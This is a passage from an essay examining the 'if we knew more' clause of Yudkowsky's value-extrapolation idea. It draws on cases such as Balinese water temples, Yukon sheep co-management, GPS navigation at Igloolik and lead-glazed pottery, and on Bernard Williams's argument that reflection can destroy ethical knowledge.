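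The method dates the conditions a story describes, but it doesn't show that the story is a memory of them. People might see an island offshore, guess that it was once part of the mainland and make up a story to explain the change. The historian David Henige had already argued in 2009 that claims about traditions from such deep time are impossible to disprove and impossible to believe. Nunn and Reid reply partly by pointing to similar stories all around the coast, and to Aboriginal rules that make particular relatives responsible for checking that others tell a story correctly. The rules make it more believable that a story could survive that long, but the number of places is weaker evidence, because people on similar coasts could make similar guesses.

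The sea-level method also has a specific problem at Port Phillip Bay, near Melbourne, where stories describe people hunting on land now under water. In 2011 a team led by the geologist Guy Holdgate reported evidence that much of the bay had dried out between about 2,800 and 1,000 years ago. If so, those stories could be accurate memories and still be thousands of years younger than the method suggests. Other sites may not have this problem. The sea-level study makes a good case that some stories may be very old, but relying on the date of any one of them would be risky.

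### Knowledge that not everyone may have

Many traditions also restrict who may know, tell or use something. At Cibecue, only medicine men and women perform the myths about how the world began. Among the Gitxsan, each adaawk belongs to a House, while other stories belong to everyone. The Confederated Tribes of the Umatilla Indian Reservation in Oregon have a category of "Women's Foods", berries and roots that some women of the tribes take responsibility for. These rules restrict different things, so a person may be free to hear a story she has no right to tell.

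Some restrictions limit who may learn the content itself. In *Foster v Mountford* (1976), Pitjantjatjara men asked a court in Australia's Northern Territory to stop the sale of a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford. They said that Mountford had learned religious secrets in confidence many years earlier, and that his book would reveal them to women, children and uninitiated men. The court stopped the sale in the Territory. The book's accuracy, which the men did not dispute, was part of the problem.

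If the "knew more" clause gives everyone the same large body of knowledge, K, each modelled Pitjantjatjara person will know what only initiated men are permitted to know. That knowledge has its standing partly because a man receives it at a certain time, from people with the authority to give it. If everyone already has it, nobody gains it through initiation. The modelled people might then conclude that initiation doesn't matter, and the AI would be relying on a conclusion drawn from a situation that its own rule had created.

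No real secret gets out when an AI models what somebody would want, which makes the case different from Mountford's book. Still, a woman who thinks it would be wrong for her to know these things may reasonably object to guidance from a version of herself who does. Many people would feel the same about advice from a version of themselves who had read a friend's diary. Yudkowsky's formula leaves some room for this, because it says that the AI should extrapolate people's wishes as they would want it to, and a wish not to know could count. (Whether an AI could respect such limits and still do its job is a question for any attempt to repair the clause.)

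But when only a few people are allowed to hold a piece of knowledge, few can check it, and outsiders may be unable to tell a real restriction from an invented one. In the 1990s, a group of Ngarrindjeri women opposed a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia, citing knowledge that they said only women could have. They gave some of it to an official inquiry in sealed envelopes. The minister, a man, banned the bridge without reading it, and a court overturned the ban partly because he had not considered the material himself. Other Ngarrindjeri women said they knew of no such tradition. A royal commission decided in 1995 that it was a fabrication, but in 2001 a federal judge who had heard further evidence was not persuaded of that.

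Restrictions on knowledge can also protect people who have power over others. If initiated men knew that a rule about women rested on a trick, the women would have a strong interest in finding out. So a restriction's existence doesn't settle whether an AI should respect it. But assuming that more knowledge is always better would mean rejecting every restriction without considering the particular case.

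### Disagreements about facts and about a word

In *Dismantling the Divide Between Indigenous and Scientific Knowledge* (1995), the political scientist Arun Agrawal argued against dividing knowledge into two kinds, Indigenous and scientific. He found that none of the usual criteria (subject matter, method and dependence on local context) separates them cleanly. Each category contains enormous variety, and philosophers of science have not agreed on a method that distinguishes science from everything else. People on both sides of the supposed divide have also exchanged crops, techniques and ideas for centuries.

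Harry Collins's study of laser builders supports Agrawal's point about context, since even physicists needed contact with someone who had already built a laser. The sturgeon programme on the Manistee also has no obvious place in a scheme with two categories. Agrawal was criticising people who wanted to help Indigenous communities. He thought some of their plans, such as storing local knowledge in central archives, contradicted their own account of why that knowledge was valuable.

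His argument makes it harder to claim that the "knew more" clause is biased against Indigenous knowledge in general. It doesn't answer the narrower charges, because a rule that admits only written statements would exclude much of what both Karuk burners and laser physicists know. Whyte (2013), in *On the role of traditional ecological knowledge as a collaborative concept*, similarly doubts that one definition of traditional ecological knowledge could satisfy everyone who uses the term.

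Seven professors at the University of Auckland set off a heated public argument in New Zealand in 2021 when they wrote to a magazine that mātauranga Māori, the knowledge tradition of the Māori, was not science. Philosopher Emily Parke and Māori earth scientist Dan Hikuroa responded in *Let's choose our words more carefully when discussing mātauranga Māori and science* (2021). They thought people were talking past one another, because "science" can mean a set of methods, a body of results or a group of institutions. Many people also hear "this isn't science" as "this is worthless". Their advice to choose words more carefully is sensible, since a Māori lunar calendar that helps people decide when to plant can be accurate whether or not people call it science.

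The American biologist Jerry Coyne accepts that mātauranga Māori contains practical knowledge, such as when and where to catch eels. He regards this as ordinary empirical knowledge, gained by observation and trial and error. He thinks the rest, including religion, legend and morality, is not knowledge and that schools should not teach it as science. In *Faith Versus Fact* (2015), he defines science broadly enough to include a plumber looking for a leak, so he would presumably count Edward's reading of the raven too, though he would not count the debt to the raven.

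Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether Ngarrindjeri people have remembered a rising sea for ten thousand years, whether the Gitxsan occupied a certain valley, whether historical tales change how people behave at Cibecue, and whether a maple tree has a spirit that can consent. Evidence bears on all of these questions, although it is much easier to get for some than for others. Coyne is right that calling something a way of knowing doesn't make its factual claims true.

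Other disagreements are mostly about the word "knowledge". McGregor uses it for a responsible way of living with other beings, and Coyne uses it for beliefs that observation has confirmed. They could agree on all the facts about sturgeon in the Manistee and still disagree about whether the release ceremony counts as knowledge. Both usages are legitimate, but each can mislead people who expect the other.

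Whether Edward owes the raven anything is a moral question that neither more evidence about ravens nor a better definition will answer. If he does, he knows something that a hunter who takes the moose and leaves nothing does not. Coyne would deny that this is knowledge, and his use of the word is closer to the one that the example of Fred's diamond suggests. But even if Coyne is right, Edward wants to repay the debt, so an AI that models him has to include that in p if not in K. A clause that only adds knowledge would then give him more facts about moose without changing his sense of what he owes. That might be enough for Edward, who already leaves the meat, but a Dene child who has never followed a raven could be given every fact about ravens and still not see why anyone would leave meat for one.

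## What happened when practical knowledge was written down or replaced?

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James Scott, is the best-known general account of what planners lose by ignoring practical knowledge. Scott used the Greek word mētis for the knowledge people gain from long experience of a particular place, animal or task. One of his examples is the advice that Squanto, a Patuxet man, reportedly gave English settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves are the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac would give a date, which might be right for one valley but two weeks too early for a colder one. Oaks come into leaf early or late depending on the spring, so Squanto's rule adjusts to the conditions. Scott argued that many grand state projects failed because officials replaced such knowledge with general rules they could apply from an office.

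The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has developed the idea further. As Irikefe explains in *The Equal Status of Indigenous Knowledge and Scientific Knowledge*, she contrasts mētis with technē, general knowledge that people can state in full and use anywhere. Technē works by changing one thing at a time. An agronomist might vary the fertiliser while keeping the seed, soil and water the same, whereas an experienced farmer responds to all of them at once. Anderson thinks rules can't capture local knowledge. That seems too strong, since the rule about the squirrel's ear fits in a sentence. Scott's evidence is also slanted, because he set out to explain failures. A book about large schemes that worked, such as smallpox vaccination, would leave a different impression.

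Field studies can show more precisely whether people in a particular place lost information, a skill, or their attachment to something they used to value. But none of these studies tests extrapolation, because the people studied were under political and economic pressure, unlike the idealised people an AI would model. *Transformative Transdisciplinarity* (Ludwig and El-Hani, 2025) describes Praia do Forte, a village in the Brazilian state of Bahia where fishing culture has virtually disappeared and hotels and holiday houses have replaced most of the fishers' homes. Nothing in this history suggests that the fishers learned some fact that made fishing seem pointless, and an idealised fisher could know everything about tourism without losing a home near the boats.

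### Water temples in Bali

Rice farmers in Bali belong to associations called subaks, which have existed since the eleventh century. Each subak shares a source of irrigation water, and temples stand where weirs divert the rivers into canals. Farmers make offerings to the Goddess of the Lake at these temples and meet there to agree on when to plant. At one weir on the Petanu river, representatives of ten subaks meet once a year at a regional temple to choose a cropping pattern for 350 hectares.

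Timing matters because water shortages and pests call for opposite planting schedules. As Galesic explains in *Evolving Centralized Institutions from the Bottom Up*, if all the farmers plant at once, those furthest from the source may not get enough water. If they stagger their planting, pests can move from field to field and always find food. When a large enough area lies fallow at the same time, the pests starve. In field data, pest losses are about 1% when farmers harvest together and 50% or more when they crop continually.

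Lansing and Miller (2004), in *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback*, reduce the problem to two farmers, one upstream of the other, each of whom would harvest 1 unit of rice if nothing went wrong. If they plant together, the upstream farmer takes all the water he needs and the downstream farmer loses a share δ of his crop. If they plant at different times, both have enough water but each loses a share ρ to pests. So the harvests are:

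- planting together: 1 upstream and 1 − δ downstream;
- planting apart: 1 − ρ each.

The upstream farmer always does better if they plant together. The downstream farmer also prefers this if the share of his crop he would lose to pests by planting apart (ρ) is at least as large as the share he would lose to drought by planting together (δ). If he would lose 50% to pests and 30% to drought, he will prefer to plant together. If pests would take only 20%, he will prefer to plant apart, and the upstream farmer may have to give him some water to change his mind. Pests therefore give upstream farmers a selfish reason to cooperate. Somebody still has to choose the date, and a temple meeting can do this without any power to punish, because both farmers gain by keeping to whatever they agree.

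In the early 1970s, the government brought the Green Revolution to Bali on the advice of consultants from the Asian Development Bank. It required farmers to grow new high-yielding rice as often as they could, two or three times a year, instead of following the temple schedules. By 1977, farmers were growing the new varieties on 70% of the terraces in south-central Bali. Harvests rose at first, but within two years local officials were reporting "chaos in the water scheduling" and rapidly growing pest populations. Planners then introduced a variety that resisted the brown planthopper, but it succumbed to a virus. The next variety resisted the virus but succumbed to a fungus. Between 1982 and 1985 harvests fell sharply, and in some areas pests destroyed almost the whole crop.

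Farmers and priests asked to go back to the temple schedules. *The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution* (Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo) says that planners thought the temples had only a religious role and saw the requests as resistance to modernity. Official reports had mentioned the system only as a "rice cult".

The anthropologist Stephen Lansing suspected that the old schedules worked better, and he and the ecologist James Kremer built a computer model to test this. *Emergent Properties of Balinese Water Temple Networks* (1993) covers 172 subaks along two rivers. The model calculated rainfall, river flow, water demand, rice growth and pests for each subak every month. When Lansing and Kremer entered the real weather and planting schedules for two harvests in 1989, the model's yields correlated with the actual ones at about 0.90.

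They then kept the environment the same and varied only the planting schedules. In one run every subak picked its schedule at random, which is roughly what had happened under the Green Revolution. In others, all 172 planted at the same time, or half of them planted a month after the rest. Yields were highest when groups of subaks planted together in the clusters the temples had actually organised. These clusters were large enough to starve the pests but small enough to spread the demand for water.

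In another experiment, the simulated subaks started with random schedules. Each year, every subak compared its harvest with those of its four closest neighbours and copied the schedule of the best neighbour if that neighbour had done better. Average yields rose from 4.9 to 8.6 tons per hectare, and the schedules stabilised within ten simulated years. The final pattern closely resembled the real one.

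This result vindicates the schedules, but it also suggests that farmers could have found them without temples. In *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces*, Lansing, Thurner and colleagues (2017) write that a later version of the model "does not require calendars or water temples", though they think both help farmers adapt when conditions change. In that version, harvests improved quickly if farmers copied their most successful neighbour or the majority, but remained worse if they copied a neighbour at random.

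The 2017 study also compared the model with satellite images of six rice-growing regions. The terraces look like a patchwork in the images because fields on the same schedule are the same colour. In both the images and the model, the number of patches larger than a given size roughly halved each time that size doubled. The match is impressive, but Lansing and colleagues acknowledge that many other processes produce similar patterns. Dryland vegetation, for example, often forms them without anyone coordinating its growth.

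Critics have questioned how much the collapse of the 1980s reveals about the temples, because the government had changed the rice, fertilisers and pesticides as well as the schedules. The anthropologists Andrew Vayda and Daniel Falvo pointed out that the pesticides also killed insects that eat pests, which could have made the outbreaks worse. Some historians think Balinese rulers had a larger part in irrigation than Lansing allows. The recovery is better evidence for the schedules than the collapse is, since harvests began to improve only after farmers went back to planting together, but no randomised trial compared the temples' schedules with the planners'.

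Bali is a good example of lost information, because the planners lacked a fact about pests that the farmers knew and tried to tell them. The selection claim describes this failure well, since the planners looked for agricultural knowledge in agricultural science and not at a shrine. The case gives little support to the format claim, because Kremer could express what mattered for the harvest in equations. An AI with good data on rainfall and planthoppers might work out the same schedule without knowing about the temples.

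There is even less sign that values changed. The temples kept their religious role throughout, and farmers pressed for the old schedules against official resistance. If anything, the new facts about pests improved outsiders' opinion of the temples. According to the National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*, officials finally acknowledged that ignoring the temples had done serious harm.

Turning the farmers' knowledge into software raised the question of who would control it. Lansing and Kremer demonstrated the model at the temple of the crater lake to the high priest and two irrigation officials, who all found it useful. The officials thought it too technical for farmers and suggested installing it in the government's irrigation offices, which had previously overruled the farmers. The scientists had hoped the model would strengthen the farmers' position, but they accepted the suggestion.

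### Counting sheep in the Yukon

Unlike the planners in Bali, officials in the southwest Yukon, in northern Canada, set out to listen to local people. In the autumn of 1995, the Kluane First Nation held a meeting in the village of Burwash Landing about the falling number of Dall sheep, a white mountain sheep that people there hunt. Those at the meeting set up a committee of First Nation people, government biologists, environmentalists and outfitters, who run hunting trips for paying clients. This kind of arrangement, in which governments and Indigenous people manage wildlife together, is called co-management.

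The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy attended all the committee's meetings over nearly three years. In *Reevaluating the Co-Management Success Story* (2003), Nadasdy reports that its members disagreed sharply about the sheep. Kluane people said the population had been falling since the 1960s and was in crisis, mainly because of hunting by outfitters. Biologists and outfitters thought a few years of bad weather had caused a small, temporary dip. Both groups opposed hunting restrictions, the outfitters adamantly.

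The committee managed to express everyone's knowledge in the forms biologists use, which Nadasdy calls "numbers and lines on maps". A good deal of it survived, since elders and hunters often knew how many sheep there had been in a place and at what time of year, and such facts fit easily on a map. Other things did not fit, such as the view of some elders and hunters that it was disrespectful to blame the weather, because this implied that the sheep were too stupid to look after themselves in their own homeland. A biologist could record that the elders held this view, but doing so would not change any figure in a population estimate.

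Even the facts that survived translation had little effect. Nadasdy found only one significant case in which committee members combined their knowledge. In July 1996, biologists counted sheep from the air and found 147 fewer than the year before, a fall of almost 26%. They had flown a month later than usual, and there was still snow on the mountains, which makes white sheep hard to see. That autumn an outfitter had eight guides count the sheep in his hunting area, and their results closely matched the aerial survey except in one zone, where they found about 100 sheep and the biologists had found none. The outfitter and the biologists concluded together that those sheep had been outside the survey area in July. By the time the committee heard about the survey, the biologists no longer believed that the population had fallen.

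Here co-management worked as its supporters say it should, but the local knowledge came from an outfitter. Nadasdy concludes that the committee never did the same with Kluane knowledge mainly because of politics, though the technical problems were real. People who opposed hunting limits welcomed an outfitter's count that removed a cause for alarm, whereas Kluane memories of a long decline supported limits.

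Part of the difference may have a less political explanation. The guides had counted sheep in the same year as the biologists, in areas that both could find on a map, whereas there was no aerial survey to compare with an elder's memory of the 1960s. But the biologists could have treated those memories as a reason to doubt that a few bad winters explained everything. The committee's work therefore supports the selection claim, though unexpectedly, because the other members left out Kluane hunters' knowledge even after it had become data.

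In *The Anti-politics of TEK* (traditional ecological knowledge), Nadasdy adds that co-management presents political and ethical questions as technical ones. A committee asks how to collect hunters' knowledge and enter it into the existing system, but never whether that system should be in charge. He thinks co-management may even extend the state's power into the communities it is meant to strengthen. An AI that knew every sheep count since 1960 would still have to decide whether a community's obligations to sheep matter.

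Several biologists on the committee considered it a model for others, while most of its First Nation members thought it had failed completely. Nadasdy doesn't generalise from it to all co-management. *Integration or co-optation?* describes a more successful case, the Alaska Beluga Whale Committee. Native hunters there suggested hypotheses, collected samples and helped to interpret the results. Although they often saw science as a tool of state control, the committee showed several signs of combining the two kinds of knowledge successfully. The study attributes this to a membership structure that gave hunters real power and to the many chances hunters and scientists had to talk. The Arctic Institute's *From Knowledge to Power* is also more optimistic, describing co-management as one way Arctic peoples have restored the standing of their knowledge. If these accounts are right, the trouble in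 the Yukon had less to do with writing knowledge down than with who decided how to use it.

Agrawal also worried about writing such knowledge down. His 1995 essay had already criticised central archives of Indigenous knowledge, and his *Indigenous Knowledge and the Politics of Classification* (2002) described how people build these databases. They pick out a useful element, separate it from the beliefs and practices around it, test it by scientific standards, and then catalogue it in general terms so that people elsewhere can use it. The Balinese schedules might become the entry "leave neighbouring rice fields fallow at the same time". This is true and might help farmers in another country, but it omits the annual meeting at which the Balinese farmers agree on a date, and the advice is hard to follow without some such meeting.

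Agrawal also thought that databases do little for the people whose knowledge they contain, because those people usually lack the power to benefit from them. Ludwig and El-Hani acknowledge a similar problem in their own work in two Bahian fishing villages, where they found that documenting local knowledge can "remain deeply extractive". The villagers answered questions, and the researchers got theses and articles. Neither complaint means that the records are inaccurate or incomplete, or that villagers lose anything but time by sharing what they know.

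### Three groups in one forest

In Bali and the Yukon, people in authority neglected what local people knew. *Folkecology and Commons Management in the Maya Lowlands* (1999), by the anthropologist Scott Atran, the psychologist Douglas Medin and their colleagues, instead compares three neighbouring groups who lived off the same land but knew different things about it. They lived in the Petén, a lowland region of northern Guatemala. The Itza' Maya are native to the area, while the Q'eqchi' Maya, from the highlands, and the Spanish-speaking Ladinos were immigrants.

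To measure ecological knowledge, the researchers paired local plants with local animals and asked people whether each helped or hurt the other. All three groups knew that plants feed animals. The Itza' also described many ways animals help plants. For example, an animal that swallows a hard seed may carry it somewhere new, while one that cracks a soft seed destroys it. Ladinos knew less about this than the Itza', and the Q'eqchi' reported the fewest relationships.

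Land use followed the same order. The researchers measured people's plots, counted trees and tested the soil. Itza' farmers cleared less forest and grew a wider variety of species, Q'eqchi' farmers did the most damage, and Ladinos were in between. The Spanish-speaking immigrants therefore looked after the forest better than the immigrant Maya, which counts against the idea that Indigenous people in general are good at conservation.

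The team also asked about values. Many Itza' believe that forest spirits protect certain species and punish people who waste them. In later work, the researchers found that the species Itza' people thought the spirits cared about tended to be those that many other plants and animals depended on. Even if the belief in spirits is false, it may have directed people's attention to important trees. If an AI corrected only that belief, the modelled Itza' farmer might still protect those trees because he also knows what they do for the forest, but a farmer who had protected them only out of fear might stop.

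Ladinos had evidently learned some of this knowledge. Many of them regarded Itza' people as experts on the forest and had social ties with them, whereas the Q'eqchi' mostly kept to their own networks. An outsider could therefore learn a good deal by living alongside the Itza' and asking them questions, without becoming one of them. This favours the weaker claim, that practice and contact help people understand a value, over the stronger claim that only insiders can understand it.

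The study shows missing information more clearly than lost skill, because the Q'eqchi' were farming a forest their grandparents had never seen and may have been very good farmers in the highlands. The study also can't show that ecological knowledge caused people to treat the forest well. Families who expect their grandchildren to live beside a forest have reason to study and protect it, and people who arrive with little security may have to clear land whatever they know. Teaching Q'eqchi' farmers about seeds and measuring their plots ten years later would give better evidence.

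### Satellite navigation at Igloolik

Satellite navigation gives people a useful fact, their exact position, so it resembles the "knew more" clause more closely than any of these cases. Inuit hunters at Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic, began to use GPS receivers in the 1990s. *Satellite Culture* (Aporta and Higgs, 2005) compared navigating by GPS with how experienced hunters find their way.

One traditional method of navigation uses snowdrifts. Uangnaq, a strong west-northwest wind, shapes the snow into hard, tongue-shaped ridges that keep pointing in the same direction after the wind changes. A hunter who crosses them at a constant angle can travel straight in the dark or in blowing snow. Hunters also use the wind, the stars, place names and remembered trails. People learn all this by making many journeys with someone who already knows how.

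GPS is much quicker to learn than traditional navigation, and it helps when familiar signs are missing. A walrus hunter who loses sight of land in fog at sea, with no snowdrifts to guide him, can use a receiver to get home. But the direct line on the screen may cross thin ice, batteries fail in the cold, and someone who has relied on the device may not know what to do without it. Elders worried about young people who travelled with a receiver before they had learned to read the land.

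This is the best example here of how a fact might lead to the loss of a skill. In the earlier notation, the receiver adds a position to K. Over several years p may change too, because a hunter who always knows where he is has less need to watch the snow. He watches it less, without necessarily deciding that watching it is worthless, and his children see him do it less.

Aporta and Higgs based their account on fieldwork and interviews, though, and did not test how well hunters navigated with and without GPS receivers. Young people in Igloolik were already spending much of the year in school, and snowmobiles had made journeys faster, leaving less time to study the ground. These changes might have weakened wayfinding even without GPS. GPS may also have kept some people hunting who would otherwise have been afraid to go out.

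It is harder to tell whether the hunters' values changed. Aporta and Higgs feared that the device would make people less engaged with the land, but a hunter with a receiver presumably still wants to hunt, and may still admire an elder who doesn't need one. An AI could also avoid the problem by adding a position to K while assuming that the modelled hunter keeps up his practice, though real hunters have limited time on the ice to learn.

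### Lead in the glaze

Practical knowledge can also miss something important. Mexican potters have used lead glazes since the Spanish brought them in the sixteenth century. These glazes melt at the modest temperatures of a wood-fired kiln and leave a bright, smooth surface, but they can also release lead into food, especially acidic food such as tomato or lime. A skilled potter can judge clay by touch and a glaze by its shine, and a good cook knows how a pot behaves on the fire, but neither can see or taste the lead. Lead's most serious effect on a child is damage to the developing brain, which may look like nothing more than slowness at school.

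Téllez-Rojo and colleagues (2019) reported on a 2018 national survey of children aged one to four in Mexican towns and villages with fewer than 100,000 inhabitants. About 22% had at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which Mexico's health authorities act. Children whose families used lead-glazed pottery tended to have more lead in their blood. Pottery is not the only source of lead, so replacing every pot would not bring that share to zero.

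No amount of apprenticeship would have produced this information. A potter with forty years' experience might honestly report that her family had always eaten from these pots without harm, and she would be the wrong person to rely on. So an AI that models someone with ten years of practice must also tell her about the lead, even if everyone in her workshop would be happier not knowing. The facts come from a laboratory, but like the facts about Fred's box, they are short, and a potter can accept them without learning chemistry.

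Lead-free glazes show what such a fact does to a craft. FONART, the Mexican government's agency for crafts, has promoted them since the 1990s. Potters who switch can keep the same clay, shapes and painted designs, so most of their skill remains useful. But they have to relearn part of the firing, because many of the new glazes need higher or steadier heat, and an old kiln can contaminate a lead-free pot with lead from earlier firings. Many potters have not switched. The new materials can cost more, and customers at a market can't see why one green bowl should have a higher price than another.

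The craft has continued where lead-free glazes came in, which is some evidence that a potter can learn an unwelcome fact about her work without losing the work. It is weaker evidence about what she values. If she always wanted to make good dishes for people to eat from, she has only replaced a bad means with a better one. But if she loved the particular shine of her grandmother's glaze, the new bowl may be safer and still not be what she wanted to make.

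## Can learning true facts destroy a value?

In the field studies, new information usually arrived along with new prices, officials or machines, so the studies can't show whether learning something true can by itself destroy a value. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that something similar can happen, concluding that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge". He called this conclusion un-Socratic because Socrates thought that nothing people hold unreflectively could be knowledge.

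### The hypertraditional society

Williams starts with what he calls thick ethical concepts, such as coward, lie, brutality and gratitude. Whether one of these concepts applies depends on the facts. If you call a man a coward for staying indoors and then learn that he never heard the alarm, you find out that you were wrong. Calling someone a coward also gives people a reason to act, for instance by not relying on him.

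Some philosophers thought that a concept like cowardice was just a neutral description combined with disapproval. Williams replies that there may be no neutral description that picks out the same cases. To predict what people will call cowardly next, an outsider has to understand why cowardice matters to them, though he need not share their concern.

Williams then imagines a "hypertraditional" society, where everyone uses the same thick concepts and hardly anyone asks whether they should. Suppose its members use one of these concepts, F, to describe a certain boy. To know that he is F, they must believe it, it must be true, and it must be no accident that they got it right. Someone who sees a die land on six knows that it did, partly because she would have believed "four" if it had landed on four. The society's members can meet the same standard, because they stop calling the boy F if they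 find out that he didn't do what they thought.

Williams uses school slang to show how an outsider can call their judgement true even though he would never say "the boy is F" himself. If only pupils may call a certain building "Weeds", a visitor can't properly say that Robertson is at Weeds, but he can say that a pupil who said so was telling the truth.

The argument can then be set out in four steps:

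1. People in an unreflective society can have ethical knowledge, which they express with thick concepts.

2. Reflection characteristically disturbs, unseats or replaces those concepts.

3. At least as things are, reflection doesn't give people ethical knowledge that they lacked before.

4. So reflection can destroy ethical knowledge.

The first step depends on how we understand what the villagers are doing. They might be trying to discover the truth about values, much as early astronomers did about the stars. In that case "the boy is F" implies that F is a good concept to judge boys by. That claim probably won't survive scrutiny, so the villagers never had knowledge to lose. Williams prefers to see their concepts as part of a way of life that they live without any theory of whether it is the best one. Anyone who disagrees with him can reject the argument at its first step.

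The third step is also open to doubt. Williams thinks that the concepts people use when they reflect, such as "right", are too general for facts to determine when they apply, as facts do for "coward". The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, citing Samuel Scheffler, replies that ethical theories also use concepts with plenty of factual content, such as consent, well-being and privacy. If reflective people can know that a doctor violated a patient's privacy, reflection may replace some of the knowledge it removes.

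By "destroy", Williams means that people lose the ability to form beliefs that use a certain concept, because they can no longer use the concept themselves. Their true beliefs don't become false, and they don't find out that they never knew anything. They see their earlier judgements as an outsider would, as knowledge they don't share.

This is a problem for the "knew more" clause, which assumes that knowledge accumulates, so that K can grow without losing anything. Williams thinks that some pieces of knowledge can't be combined. One kind of observer may know that a surface is one colour, and another kind may know that it is a different colour, but nobody can know that it is both. Similarly, perhaps no single person could hold everything that people in different societies have known about how to live.

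But in Williams's argument, reflection causes the damage, and adding a fact to K need not make anyone reflect. A hunter can learn how accurate satellite navigation is without asking whether his way of life is a good one. The argument applies to the "if we knew more" clause only where new facts prompt reflection, as facts about how other societies live often do.

### Moore, Altham and the way back

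A. W. Moore criticised Williams's conclusion in *Can reflection destroy knowledge?* (1991) but later partly defended it in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* (2003). His *More on Williams on Ethical Knowledge and Reflection* (2024) defends it against the charge of incoherence.

Moore starts with cases that nobody disputes. A juggler who thinks about what his hands are doing may no longer know how to go on. A flustered exam candidate who wonders why she is about to write "Early Gothic" may no longer know that it is the right answer. Either could recover the knowledge without having to stop reflecting, but in the cases that interest Williams, people can't recover what they knew while they keep reflecting.

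Moore finds a strong objection in Williams's own book on Descartes, which holds that knowledge is of "what is there anyway". If people in two very different societies both have knowledge, we should be able to explain how both bodies of knowledge fit into one world. Explaining this requires reflection, in the sense of standing back from both sets of judgements. So it seems that knowledge must survive reflection to count as knowledge.

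Moore replies that we can recognise people's knowledge without sharing it. In 1960, people knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it, but the same judgement would be false if we made it now, because we live at a later time. On Williams's view, a change of ethical outlook has a similar effect. Moore admits that the comparison is imperfect, because we can still say "nobody has ever walked on the moon", though falsely, whereas people who have lost a thick concept can't use it sincerely at all.

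Nobody can return to 1960 because time has passed, but it is less obvious why people can't go back to an ethical concept. Moore suggests that new understanding shows that some of the beliefs that gave the concept its point are false. For example, people might sort one another by a concept that they think matches a genetic difference, then learn that no such difference exists. Many of their judgements may have been correct by the concept's own standards, but it is hard to see how they could go back to using it with confidence. Moore is more sceptical about this part of Williams's view than about the rest, and he leaves open whether "can't" means anything stronger than "would find it very difficult to".

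In a reply to critics that Moore quotes, Williams gave the example of chastity, saying that modern societies have come "to give it up, lose hold on it, or simply drift away from it". These are different ways to lose a concept. People might give up chastity because they stop believing something false about women's nature, or drift away from it merely because they have started to think about other things.

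Altham's *Reflection and confidence* (1995) shows how discouraging Williams's account is. On that account, when reflection destroys ethical knowledge, new ethical knowledge doesn't replace it, and people can't get the old knowledge back by ceasing to reflect. They can still have confidence, which Williams regards as mainly a social state that depends on upbringing, institutions and public discussion. Altham explains that confidence can survive reflection in favourable conditions, but people don't get it by reflecting. If that is right, and an AI modelled people thinking harder and harder about their values without modelling a society that supported those values, the modelled people might lose their confidence for reasons unrelated to any new fact.

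### Why Williams did not want less reflection

Williams thought that discouraging questions to protect traditional ways of life would lead to "nothing but disaster", though someone who accepts his argument might want to try it. He compared it to the case of a parent who finds that having children has disrupted her life, but who can't get her old life back by killing them.

One of his reasons was that people aren't necessarily best off having ethical knowledge. Villagers who knew exactly which boys were F, for example, might have been better off without the word. As people lose ethical knowledge, they may learn about human nature, history and what the world is actually like, and come to understand their own values better. The hierarchies of the past often relied on myths that made them seem religiously or metaphysically necessary. Williams thought it right to ask whether people accepted such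 a myth only because of the power it was supposed to justify.

He also thought that nobody can deliberately return to an unreflective life, because anyone who succeeded would have to forget having tried. Modern people can't take up the life of a surviving traditional society, any more than they can live as medieval samurai, though members of those societies can take up some form of modern life. He thought small attempts to recreate the past tend to be ludicrous and large ones hideous.

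This asymmetry should worry anyone who extrapolates values. If people can move from the village to the city but not back, a process that keeps moving them will tend to leave them in the city, whichever life is better.

Williams did not want unlimited reflection either. Reflection takes up what he called psychological space, and how much of it people should do depends on what they think makes a life worth living. A society devoted to what John Stuart Mill called "experiments in living" rules out some kinds of life, possibly including the best. Smyth argues in *The inevitability of inauthenticity* that Williams can't escape the alienation that reflection brings, and that no other ethical theory can avoid confronting the same problem. If so, the problem would affect an economist's values as much as a weaver's.

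### Fred and the celestial beings

Williams's phrase about chastity covers both correction and erosion. Correction is the loss of a value that rested on a false belief. Erosion happens when new information weakens a value that did not rest on a false belief, by displacing the practice or attention behind it. Fred's wish to be free of hate, which survives the loss of his belief in celestial beings, is an example of neither. Yudkowsky uses this wish to work out whether Fred really wants to commit a murder.

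In an example of Yudkowsky's, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve. Fred says Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him, but someone who could look inside Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve and has made up this justification. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky therefore does not count the killing as part of what Fred really wants.

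An AI that deleted every wish attached to a false belief would have deleted Fred's wish to be free of hate, and might then have helped him kill Steve. The myth seems to have given Fred a picture of what he wanted to be, not his reason for wanting it. But Yudkowsky stipulates that Fred's wish survives his learning the truth. Another islander might have tried to give up hatred only because he expected to live for ever as pure energy, and might have stopped trying once he learned that he wouldn't.

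### Telling correction from erosion

One test is to ask whether the value rested on a false belief, by imagining that the person loses only that belief while the practice and everything else about their life stay the same. If villagers sing a song only to cure fevers, they will stop once they learn that it doesn't work, and that counts as correction. What Xunzi's mourner values clearly doesn't rest on a false belief, since he already knows that no ghost will eat the food. Real cases are harder to judge because people often don't know what their values rest on. The villagers' song may also have been the one occasion when the whole village met.

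Moore's account of thick concepts is also hard to classify. The people in his genetic example lose their concept because of a false belief, so the loss looks like a correction. But that belief was about why the concept mattered, and the judgements they made with the concept may all have been true.

Another test is whether someone who knew both the facts and the practice would regret the loss. Yudkowsky already relies on regret when he says that giving Fred the empty box is wrong partly because Fred will predictably wish he had chosen the other one. But people who have lost a practice, or never had it, may not know what they are missing, so the person asked should know both. This works fairly well for skills, because the same woman can understand satellites and know how to read snow. It may be impossible for thick concepts. If Williams is right, a woman who fully understands the history of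 chastity can't also see conduct as unchaste in the way her great-grandmother did, so nobody can compare the two views from experience.

Regret can also mislead, since people sometimes miss a comforting illusion. A widow might wish she had never found out about her husband's affair, but her old picture of the marriage would still be false. So the question about regret is useful only alongside the question about false beliefs.

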